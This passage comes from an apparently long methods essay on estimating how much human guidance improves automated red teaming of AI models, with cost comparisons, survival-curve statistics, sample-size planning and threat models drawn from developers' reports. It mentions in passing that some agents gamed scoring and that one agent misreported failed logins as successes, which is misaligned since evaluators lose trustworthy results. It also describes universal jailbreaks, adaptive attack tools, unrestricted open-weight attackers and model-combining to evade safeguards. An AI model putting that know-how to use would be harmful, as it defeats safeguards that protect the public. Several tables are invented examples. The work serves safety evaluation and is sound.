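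If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their 112 hours at $150 an hour would have cost $16,800, which is close to what the agents cost. The agents cost only $22 an hour but used seven times as many hours. They achieved far more for the money, but the hourly rates alone don't show that.

Each agent in the experiment also received some very cheap guidance at the start, a different and deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and closed a little under 69% of the gap. If the suggestions took a person an hour to write, they added less than 1% to the total cost. A model might have written equally good ones, and Chen and colleagues later found no gain from much more detailed human ideas. In this experiment, prescribing a fixed sequence of work steps badly hurt the agents' progress.

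The $22 can't serve as a standard price for an automated attacker because part of it paid for training models, which most attackers don't do. The $4 that Chen and colleagues gave counts only model fees, and neither figure includes pay for the people who designed the experiments. In the April experiment, people also had to catch and disqualify agents that gamed the scoring.

### AI agents and professional penetration testers

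The most detailed comparison of human and AI costs comes from ordinary computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervising model sends other models to investigate leads in parallel. One version ran on GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour, and the other used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour. Both ran for 16 hours, but the study counted only the first ten.

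| Attacker | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |

The mixed version came second, behind one professional and ahead of nine, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. The GPT-5 version came seventh, so its cheaper findings were less valuable.

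How much cheaper ARTEMIS is than a professional depends on which costs are included. Lin and colleagues compare it with an average US salary, about $60 an hour, instead of the $2,000 they paid. At $60 an hour, a professional's valid finding costs about $87, not far above the $66 for mixed-model ARTEMIS. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, but a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. Including one of these observers at $60 an hour raises the cost per finding to about $130 for both versions of ARTEMIS, above the professional's $87. An observer who could safely watch several agents at once would add less to the cost of each finding.

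Professionals and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server answered "OK" while sending ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional broke into. Modern browsers wouldn't load the server's page, and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. One of the best professionals noticed a promising server early and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sends another agent to follow up a lead as soon as it finds one.

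People and agents worked separately here, but a follow-up test comes closer to measuring how much guidance adds. Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS look for each one with five levels of hints, for up to two hours per attempt. It succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts with the three stronger levels and 1 of 8 with the two weaker ones. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS mainly has trouble recognising what is worth pursuing and can usually carry out the attack once it knows.

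Two hours of ARTEMIS cost about $36, so a guide who could supply such hints would be very good value. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers. In a real test, the price of a hint includes all the hours a person spends looking for something worth hinting at, including time spent on hints that lead nowhere.

### Which costs carry over to attacks on models

Experts' wages and the fees for running agents also apply to red teaming models, as does the cost of checking invalid or duplicate reports, which made up 18% of the mixed version's reports and 45% of the GPT-5 version's. Evaluators should count the hours they pay people for. Lin and colleagues found no link between success and the time participants spent actively typing, and some professionals started a scan and came back later for the results.

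The cost of watching an agent carries over less well to chatbots. The observers were there because an agent might damage a network that thousands of people were using. A saved copy of a chatbot has no other users, so a developer can attack it with much less supervision. But commercial models have a fee for each message, and the network had none. Judging may also cost more, because a technician can confirm a break-in by repeating it, but checking whether a dangerous answer is correct may require a biologist.

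Some of the human advantage in the study won't carry over to text chatbots, which have no graphical interface to confuse an agent. Getting caught also had no consequences for either side, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. An estimate of an outside attacker's costs has to include the cost of getting caught, as well as the cost of banned accounts.

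### Success curves and falling prices

A result at one budget can easily mislead, so evaluators should report success over the range of budgets a plausible attacker might have. Here is the earlier example with some invented results for the guided team at other budgets.

| Budget per assistant | Program alone | Guided team | Gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
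| $2,000 | 45% | 45% | None |
| $3,500 | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| $8,000 | 75% | 84% | 9 points |

Hiring the guide hurts results at the smallest budget, where the wage uses up money needed for the program, and clearly helps at the largest. An evaluator who published only one row could report that guidance hurts, does nothing or helps, depending on the row.

One set of long runs is enough to draw the curve for the program alone. The evaluator records how much each run had spent when it succeeded, and the success rate at $1,000 is the share of assistants broken before spending reached $1,000. Guided teams need separate runs at two or three budgets, because a guide with $1,000 to spend will work differently from one with $8,000. Some programs also stop before the money runs out. In the penetration-testing study, OpenAI's Codex finished in under 20 minutes, and another agent, CyAgent, in just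 under two hours. The evaluator should spend the remaining money on restarting such a program, or it will use only a fraction of the budget the people had.

Even a full curve goes out of date when model prices fall. Suppose prices halve while the expert still charges $150 an hour. The program's original run now costs $1,000, and the guided team costs $2,500. Spending $2,500 on the program alone now buys a run that used to cost $5,000, which breaks 65% of assistants. Guidance has gone from a gain of 3 percentage points to a loss of 5, and the highest wage at which the guide is worth hiring has fallen from $200 an hour to $100.

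A report should list hours, queries, tokens and computing time separately, along with the prices used and their date, so that readers can redraw the curves with current prices. A new attacking model still requires a new trial, because a better model may need less human help or make better use of it.

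## Estimating uplift from the results

Suppose the bookshop owner runs two of the five conditions, automation alone and live steering, on 24 versions of the assistant. Six guides steer four runs each. Every run has a budget of $3,000, including the guide's wage, and ends at the first confirmed break. The developer withdraws two versions partway through, which cuts short both runs on each. The invented results are below.

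| | Program alone | Guided team |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at the first break | $200, $400, $700, $1,100, $1,600, $2,100, $2,400, $2,700, $2,900 | $600, $800, $900, $1,200, $1,400, $1,500, $1,800, $2,000, $2,200, $2,300, $2,500, $2,800 |
| Cut short while unbroken | $1,300, $2,200 | $1,000, $1,700 |
| Unbroken at $3,000 | 13 runs | 10 runs |

The guided team broke 12 assistants and the program alone broke 9. Dividing both counts by 24 would treat the runs that ended early as failures at the full budget. Leaving those runs out would discard useful information, such as the fact that one assistant withstood $2,200 of attacks.

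### Curves that include the unbroken targets

Statisticians call a run *censored* if it ended before the event they were waiting for. The 23 runs that reached $3,000 without a break are censored too, since any of them might have succeeded at $3,100. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they usually deal with it by drawing a *Kaplan–Meier curve*. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, the method multiplies the chances of surviving each successive step:

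S(now) = S(before) × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here S is the share of targets still unbroken, *n* is the number of runs still going just before the step, and *d* is the number of those runs that break their target at that step. A censored run counts in *n* until it ends. Breaks can go into one row if no censored run ends between them.

| Condition | Spending | Runs still going | Breaks | Share surviving | Unbroken so far |
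|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | Up to $1,300 | 24 | 4 | 20/24 | 83.3% |
| | $1,300 to $2,200 | 19 | 2 | 17/19 | 74.6% |
| | $2,200 to $3,000 | 16 | 3 | 13/16 | 60.6% |
| Guided team | Up to $1,000 | 24 | 3 | 21/24 | 87.5% |
| | $1,000 to $1,700 | 20 | 3 | 17/20 | 74.4% |
| | $1,700 to $3,000 | 16 | 6 | 10/16 | 46.5% |

The share broken is 100% minus the last column, and it rises in steps as spending grows. Here are both step curves at four budgets.

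| Budget | Program alone | Guided team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 8.3% | 0% | −8.3 points |
| $1,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |
| $2,000 | 21.1% | 34.9% | 13.9 points |
| $3,000 | 39.4% | 53.5% | 14.1 points |

The method assumes that the reason a run ended early is unrelated to how likely it was to succeed. That is probably true when a developer withdraws a version, but it is false when a guide quits because an assistant looks unbreakable. In that case, the evaluator should count the run as unbroken at the full budget. If the two guided runs that ended early had ended this way, the guided team's rate would be 12/24, or 50%.

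Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied this kind of analysis to automated attacks on AI agents. They measured effort in attack plans, up to ten per request, and treated requests still unbroken after all ten as censored. They also summarised each curve by the area under it, which is larger when breaks come earlier. When spending is measured in dollars, that area is the average amount an attacker has left if it stops at the first break. It is about $547 for the program alone and $698 for the guided team. The difference is modest because the guides' reading time delays their first breaks.

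If human hours weren't recorded, the evaluator has to estimate them before drawing any curve. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated them from query logs. The researchers divided time into intervals, counted a tester as active in any interval with at least one query, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that testers may have overstated those hours. An error like this shifts only the guided curve, so it can create or hide an uplift.

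No curve should extend past the largest budget in the trial. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attacks that keep sending altered copies of a request until one works. Small sets of requests followed the same trend as the whole population at first, then diverged because the hardest request in each set determined what was left. Larger sets diverged later. With 24 assistants, one or two unusually resistant ones could determine a curve's shape at $30,000.

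### The gap at $3,000

The gap depends so much on the budget that the owner, who cares only about the $3,000 budget, should have written that figure down before the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers choose a single primary outcome in advance and, if they change it, publish both the original and the new analysis.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Talokar and colleagues use Greenwood's formula to get one for a Kaplan–Meier curve. The variance, the square of the standard error, is

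S² × the sum of *d* / (*n* × (*n* − *d*))

For the program alone, the sum is 4/(24 × 20) + 2/(19 × 17) + 3/(16 × 13) = 0.0289. Multiplying by 0.606² gives a variance of 0.0106 and a standard error of 10.3 points. The guided team's standard error is 10.6 points. If the two sets of runs were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √(10.3² + 10.6²) = 14.8 points. The interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −15 to 43 points.

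But the runs are related, because both conditions attacked the same assistants. Suppose the 22 assistants that stayed in the trial to the end divide up like this:

| | Guided team broke it | Guided team failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone broke it | 7 | 2 |
| Program alone failed | 5 | 8 |

The 15 assistants on which both sides had the same result don't help to separate them. The gap comes from the other seven, five of which only the guided team broke and two of which only the program broke. It is 3/22, or 13.6 points, slightly below the earlier figure because this count omits the withdrawn versions. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and *n* = 22, the standard error is

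√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 11.7 points

which gives an interval of −9 to 37 points. Ignoring the pairing on these 22 assistants would give a standard error of 14.9 points, so matching by target was worth as much as testing about 60% more assistants. It still leaves a lot of doubt. If guidance had no effect, each of the seven would be a coin toss, and seven tosses split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45% of the time.

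Talokar and colleagues also use pairing, in a *Cox model* that compares conditions only within the same request. It estimates a *hazard ratio*, which is how many times likelier one condition is than the other to succeed at its next attempt, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. When each target gets one run per condition, the estimate is the number of targets one condition broke first divided by the number the other broke first. Suppose the guided team was first on ten assistants and the program on four, which gives a ratio of 2.5. If all four of the program's successes came in the first $1,100 and nine of the guided team's ten came later, 2.5 describes neither period well. A hazard ratio is useful when the advantage is fairly steady, which is unlikely if the guide spends the first hours reading.

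### Six guides

The interval of −9 to 37 points describes what these six guides might do on more assistants of the same kind. Six different guides might do better or worse, and the evaluator has to look at each guide's results separately to see by how much.

| Guide | Assistants compared | Only guided team broke | Only program broke | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
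| Third | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first guide accounts for the whole uplift, and the gains of the other five average zero. If the evaluator treats the trial as six measurements, one per guide, the average gain is 12.5 points and the interval runs from −24 to 49. Part of the extra width comes from having only six guides, which requires a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96.

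Trials that assign whole classrooms or clinics to a treatment have the same structure, and their methods carry over directly. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the results within one group are. For guides, it is 0 if knowing who steered a run doesn't help to predict the result, and 1 if each guide always gets the same result. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the *design effect*, the factor by which such grouping raises the number of trials needed:

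1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

where *m* is the number of trials per person. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect shows how many independent trials they are worth. With a correlation of 0.2, six experts who each run ten sessions supply 60/2.8, or about 21. If each runs 100 sessions, the 600 are worth about 29, and the figure can never pass 30 however long they work. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case. When everyone in a group is identical, measuring a second person from it adds nothing.

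Six experts may still be enough for an owner who plans to hire one of them, but they are too few to show how much experts in general would add.

### How many trials it takes

Before a trial, the evaluator should work out how large it must be to detect an uplift that would matter. Suppose the program alone breaks 40% of targets and the guided team breaks 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting that difference (*80% power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent trials per condition is then

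(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the uplift would roughly quadruple the required sample size, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

With ten trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which raises the number of trials needed from 170 to 476. The correlation is a guess, and the number needed depends heavily on it.

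| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Trials per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 247 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 476 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 782 | 79 |

Nobody has published this correlation for people guiding automated attackers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. Four of the five most transferable templates in the 2026 prompt-injection contest came from one person each. This suggests that attack skill varies more than skill in a typical seminar group, so 0.2 may well be too low. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns that planners seldom have a reliable value, and cites a review in which only 20% of primary care trials had allowed for grouping when choosing their sample size.

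The figure of 476 applies when people take part in both conditions, as in a comparison of human seeds with live steering. When one condition is the program alone, it has no guide, so only the guided runs need the factor of 2.8, and the requirement falls to about 326 trials per condition and 33 guides. Extra automated runs are cheap and reduce the number of guides a little further, but even with unlimited automated runs, the evaluator would still need about 25.

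Pairing by target also helps. In the bookshop data, the correlation between the two conditions' results on the same assistant is about 0.4. Ignoring the grouping by guide, an evaluator would then need about 102 targets, each attacked once in each condition, for a total of 204 runs instead of 340. Pairing saves runs only if the targets differ in difficulty.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter standard for new claims, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which would raise the required sample from 170 to about 288, or to 808 after allowing for the grouping. It also estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as experts and novices, takes about four times the sample. The stricter standard makes sense in a young field, where researchers want to avoid building on chance results. It suits a release decision less well, because a developer may do more damage by missing a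 real uplift than by preparing for one that doesn't exist.

The bookshop trial, with 24 assistants, is far too small by any of these standards. A trial this small can also overstate the uplift when it finds one. With a standard error of 14.8 points, the gap must reach 29 points before the interval excludes zero. If the true uplift is 15 points, any gap that large is at least 1.9 times the true value.

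An interval that includes zero also doesn't show that guidance adds nothing. To claim that guidance adds less than 10 percentage points, the evaluator needs the top of the interval to be below 10, and here it is 49. Even if the success rate were 40% with or without guidance, the evaluator would need about 377 independent trials per condition to have an 80% chance of getting an interval whose top is below 10.

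In the bookshop study, at $3,000 per assistant, live steering raised the share of assistants broken by an estimated 12.5 points compared with the same program alone, with a 95% interval from −24 to 49. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends also reporting what a study was too small to show. This study was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a substantial loss.

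### What carries over from human uplift trials

Most guidance on such trials covers the opposite comparison, in which a person is given an AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools allow. The same focus on the added amount applies to a person guiding automated red teaming.

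*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Their studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If a trial split 110 people evenly into two groups, and each person attempted one task that the control group completed 40% of the time, the uplift would have to be about 26 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trials that score partial progress can detect smaller uplifts.

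Several difficulties the practitioners described apply to guidance with little change. One interviewee saw far more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, a problem that saved copies avoid. Participants' skill with AI tools varies and improves over time. A study can cover only a few of the many routes to harm, so finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on the others. In the bookshop example, a trial limited to finding the murderer's name can't show how much a guide would add to a search for customers' addresses.

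Cheating by the control group is less of a worry here than in studies with a "no AI" group, whose members can open a chatbot at home. An automated attacker can't seek out human guidance, but the staff who look after the unguided runs may supply it. An engineer who restarts a stalled run with a better prompt has supplied guidance and should record it in the log.

Expectations also affect only the guided runs, so some of the measured gap may reflect the guide's morale. Paskov and colleagues report that people usually can't be kept from knowing whether they have an AI, and what they expect of it may change how hard they work. A guide may likewise give up early on a program with a poor reputation. Whether this effect counts as an error depends on what the measurement is for, since morale affects real attackers too.

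Human trials are also hard to repeat. One interviewee pointed out that reviewers may ask for results on a newer model, but that a human trial, unlike a benchmark, needs new participants each time. The AI evaluator METR (2026) similarly concluded from a biology trial that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. In a guidance trial, the half without a guide is easy to repeat, so a developer can rerun the program alone before every release and save the guided comparison for major changes to the attacker or the safeguards. The program's new failure rate is then the most a guide could add to its success rate.

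### What zero breaks prove

Sometimes no session breaks a well-guarded model. If the true chance of a break is *p* per session, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent sessions is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one break.

Drug researchers use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the bound at 3/*n*, or 5% for the 60 sessions here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* instead recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. The exact calculation also works at any level, and at 99% confidence it gives a bound of 7.4%.

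An upper bound of 5% per session still allows a high risk over many sessions. If the true rate were 4.9%, an attacker who ran 50 independent sessions would have a 92% chance of at least one break.

The sessions also have to be independent. If six people ran ten each, with a correlation of 0.2 between sessions by the same person, the 60 sessions give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper bound is closer to 13%. 智东西 reports an exercise in which two outside teams found no universal jailbreak in more than 42,000 requests. The upper bound is 0.007% if each request counts as an independent trial, but 78% if each team counts as one trial. The second calculation is much better for predicting whether the next team will succeed, because requests from one team share the same ideas.

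The bound covers only attackers like those in the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, which helps show where evidence is thin. If 48 of the 60 sessions had novice guides and 12 had experts, the bound for experts is 22%. The results give no bound for a kind of attacker who never took part, such as a state-sponsored team.

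*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking of any count of zero how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. In red teaming, the equivalent questions are whether the judge would have recognised a break and whether the sessions were as long as a real attacker's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when a red team has limited access or resources.

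If none of 60 guided sessions succeeds, the guided success rate is below about 5%, so guidance can't have added more than about 5 percentage points for those guides at that budget.

### Strategies that nobody found

Success rates don't show how many ways of attacking a target remain undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, so they mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) applies this idea to software and calls it the *Lincoln index*. One team looks for flaws and leaves them unfixed, and a second team then searches the same code.

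Anthropic's comparison of attack strategies supplies the numbers for such an estimate. Of the 48 types of strategy that people used, Anvil also found 30, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the strategies that exist, its own 36 are 62.5% of the total, and the total is

48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

The two sides together found 54, which leaves between three and four undiscovered. Chance alone could put the total anywhere up to about 62.

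That estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find and that people and Anvil search independently. Suppose there are 100 strategies, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. People find 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones, while Anvil finds 80% and about 7%. People would then find 48 strategies and Anvil 36, with an overlap of about 30. These totals match the observed counts, but about 46 strategies would remain undiscovered. The overlap is large because both find mostly obvious strategies, and this makes the search look more complete than it was.

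Real searches for flaws show this unevenness. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, some types of flaw are much more likely than others to be rediscovered, and that severe flaws are rediscovered more often. Claude learned from text that people wrote, which is another reason people and Anvil may miss the same strategies. For example, a strategy that nobody has described may be missing from both lists.

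The estimate also depends on how Claude sorted the strategies. If it had treated ten of the 30 shared types as separate human and machine versions, the overlap would be 20 and the estimate 86.4. The method also requires a fixed target, but these attacks came from tests on several generations of classifiers. So 57.6 is best read as a rough minimum.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions another approach, planting known flaws and counting how many the testers find. The bookshop owner could put ten weaknesses into a spare copy of the assistant and run both conditions on it. If the program alone finds four and the guided team finds seven, the owner learns something about what the guide adds, even if neither can break the real assistant. But the owner can plant only weaknesses someone has already thought of.

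## Using the estimate to choose a threat model

A *threat model* states who the assumed attacker is, what they want, and what skill, tools, access and time they have. Every safety test implies one. An unguided weekend run against the bookshop assistant covers a rival who leaves the same program running by itself. The owner can use an uplift estimate to tell whether the result also covers a rival who guides the program.

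### Four attackers

Attackers differ in their skill at attacking models and in the tools they have. Four combinations cover most of the cases a developer needs to consider.

| Attacker | Test that can stand in | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with public tools | Published attack programs and known jailbreaks, with default settings | Before every release, and when an important new tool comes out |
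| Novice with a strong automated attacker | The developer's own automated attacker, with no human seeds or steering | Before every release, if outsiders could plausibly get a similar tool |
| Expert working by hand | A bug bounty or hired testers | When a product or safeguard is too new for existing programs to attack well |
| Expert guiding automation | The same automated attacker with a skilled guide | Before major releases, unless the uplift estimate makes it unnecessary |

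A threat model should state both the attacker's skill at attacking models and their knowledge of the harmful subject, since the two are different. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000, but such a person might still be very good at jailbreaks.

Replaying old jailbreaks is too weak a test to represent the first attacker, because even public tools can adapt to a target's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used HackAgent, a free toolkit, to run four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. A summary of the same work, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that fixed disguises almost never worked, while the strongest adaptive search broke Opus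 4.8 on more than 11% of requests. The researchers knew how to set up the toolkit, so a real novice might do somewhat worse.

When a strong tool becomes public, novices can mount attacks that previously required an unusually capable attacker. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As long as only government testers can run such a technique, it represents an unusually capable attacker. Once working code is free to download, every developer should include it in the routine test for novice attackers.

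For the third attacker, the results of the best testers matter much more than the average. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four answered all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours.

The fourth attacker is the most expensive to imitate, and the uplift estimate shows when a developer can skip that test.

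### A decision rule

Suppose the owner will accept at most a 10% chance that a rival with $3,000 gets an ending. The owner should add the top of the uplift interval to the highest plausible success rate for the program alone. If the total is under 10%, the automated test can represent the guided expert.

| Case | Program alone | Uplift interval, in points | Highest plausible guided rate | Decision |
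|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and well measured | No breaks in 60 runs, so at most 5% | −2 to 3 | 8% | Rely on the automated test |
| Large | At most 5% | 8 to 20 | 25% | Add a guided test or a safety margin |
| Uncertain | At most 5% | −24 to 49 | 54% | Add a guided test or a safety margin |
| Already failing | 15 breaks in 60 runs, or 25% | Any | Not needed | Repair the assistant first |

The uncertain interval comes from the bookshop trial, and it would be too wide to justify relying on automation even if its best estimate were zero. In the last case, a guided test would waste money because no result could make the assistant acceptable. Even a negative uplift wouldn't, since a rival who finds that guidance hurts can stop using it.

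Adding the two upper limits is cautious, because the true values are unlikely to both be that high. A more serious problem is that an uplift in points measured on easier targets may not hold for a well-guarded target, so it is better to base that target's safety margin on the budget multiple *k*.

Suppose the program has a 0.05% chance of success in each hour, and the assumed rival has 50 hours. The program alone would succeed 2.5% of the time in that period. If *k* is 4, the owner can run the program alone for 200 hours instead of running a guided test, and it would succeed 9.5% of the time, just under the limit. But if the interval for *k* extends to 6, the owner should run it for 300 hours. The success rate then rises to 13.9%, which is over the limit, so the owner has to strengthen the assistant or measure guidance more precisely. A developer who uses such a multiple should publish it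 with the evidence for it. If the program's success rate levels off too low for any *k* to exist, the owner has to run a guided test.

If the guidance consists of new strategies, people should spend their time developing strategies the program can reuse instead of steering it live. The evaluator can check whether the strategies are reusable by giving the guide's notes to a fresh copy of the program and running it on new targets. If the copy does as well as the guided team did, the program can use the ideas without the guide. An expert who spends 16 hours developing strategies at $150 an hour costs $2,400, or $200 per release if the program uses them on 12 releases. Ten hours of live steering per release at the same rate would cost $1,500 per release, or $18,000 in total.

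If the copy falls short, the guide was probably contributing something that depends on the target's replies, such as spotting a false success. The developer then needs a person present during the test.

Stored strategies lose their value once the developer trains the safeguards to block them. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer doesn't train on the red team's messages, except through the patching process it also uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards might block the testers' usual attacks but fail against other people's. A developer with a library of human strategies should likewise keep some of them out of training.

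### When the attacker's model refuses to help

Developers usually run their automated attackers on a model with its safeguards off, but the safeguards on a public model could block most of an outsider's sessions, as 智东西 reports of Anvil. The developer's test can therefore exaggerate the danger from outsiders. If the developer responds with stricter classifiers, those classifiers will block more requests that are harmless, and the attacker they are meant to stop may not exist.

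An outsider doesn't have to use a guarded model, because anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it to stop refusing, and connect it to an attack tool. A skilled person may also find one jailbreak for the attacking model and reuse it in every session. This kind of help can distort a trial of how guidance affects the search, but the evaluator should count it in a threat model because it is a real advantage of having an expert.

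The evaluator could settle the question by running the same tool on three attacking models, each with and without a human guide. The results here are invented.

| Attacking model | Program alone | With an expert guide | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model, safeguards off | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
| Public model, safeguards on | 3% | 25% | 22 points |
| Best open-weight model | 35% | 48% | 13 points |

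Guidance matters a great deal for outsiders, because the guide makes up for a weaker or less willing model. A developer who ran only the first pair of tests would miss this and conclude that guidance hardly matters. Even with a guide, the best outside team succeeds 48% of the time, less often than the developer's program does alone. In this example, the developer's unguided test already covers a guided outsider, with the unrestricted model providing the safety margin. That won't always be true, because a guided outsider could overtake the developer's program if open-weight models improve or the guide finds strategies that the program misses.

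The comparison is also only as reliable as its assumption about who can get an unrestricted model. A state that trains its own models may have one, and so may someone who steals one from a developer.

### When attackers combine models

Attackers can also have one model do the parts of a task that another refuses. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic applied a strict rule that the protected model had to perform every step. This rule disqualified nine of the 11 breaks that outside experts reported.

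A good argument for the strict rule is that a developer wants to know what its own safeguards prevent, and a helper with no safeguards might have completed the task by itself. If every assisted break counted, a strong enough helper would make any target look broken, however little the target contributed. The argument against the rule is that attackers care only about the result, and a protected model might supply the one difficult step that the helper couldn't do. Under the strict rule, this would not count as a break. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models, black markets and paid crowdworkers, since a real attacker could.

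Running the helper alone would show which argument applies. Suppose it completes 40% of the tasks by itself. If it completes 45% when it can also send requests to the protected model, that model has added 5 points, and most of the assisted breaks are weak evidence about its safeguards. If it completes 75%, the protected model has added 35 points, and counting only strict breaks would miss a serious weakness. Until someone runs that control, developers should publish counts of both strict and assisted breaks. Guidance matters here too, because an expert may be better than a program at planning which model should do which step.

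### The attackers in official documents

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. In the first step, developers should name the attackers they considered and any assumptions they made, but AISI leaves the choice of attacker to them. It also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

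Anthropic made that choice in its May 2025 report, which concerns models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed that such a person would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak that preserves most of the model's ability. The report discusses seven ways to get that help:

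- using a jailbreak that is already public, which Anthropic considers the most likely
- finding a new one
- getting a secret one from someone else, for instance on a black market
- exploiting an exemption for trusted users
- stealing the model
- using a copy that someone else has stolen
- asking questions that look harmless.

The main attacker in Anthropic's threat model is therefore a novice using public tools, and experts matter mostly because they make those tools. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it would notice and fix them quickly. It also paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needs 50 hours.

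The report considers it unlikely that an attacker would find a new jailbreak and be able to keep using it, because the attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other testers did. That argument was reasonable when nearly everyone searched by hand, but strong automated attackers complicate it. An attacker with something like Anvil might well find a jailbreak before the bounty hunters do, although a developer with the same tool might find it first. Which side finds it first could depend on guidance uplift. If a skilled guide helps the program as much as quadrupling its budget would, a developer who runs it unguided needs about four times the budget of a guided attacker to keep up.

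The challenge results also suggest that using someone else's universal jailbreak takes some effort. Even after testers had answered seven of the eight questions, each needed at least three more hours to answer the last. A novice who downloads a template might take longer than its author, or might need an automated attacker to adapt it.

Anthropic's later documents keep much of this structure. Its February 2026 risk report again treats the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks separately from "other threat variants", and has a second threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Webull, by the August 2026 report the company was acting as though its models could significantly assist the relevant attackers, but it didn't conclude that they could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. It rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty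 about the second. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, describes the report's weapons threat model as less formal than its model of misaligned AI.

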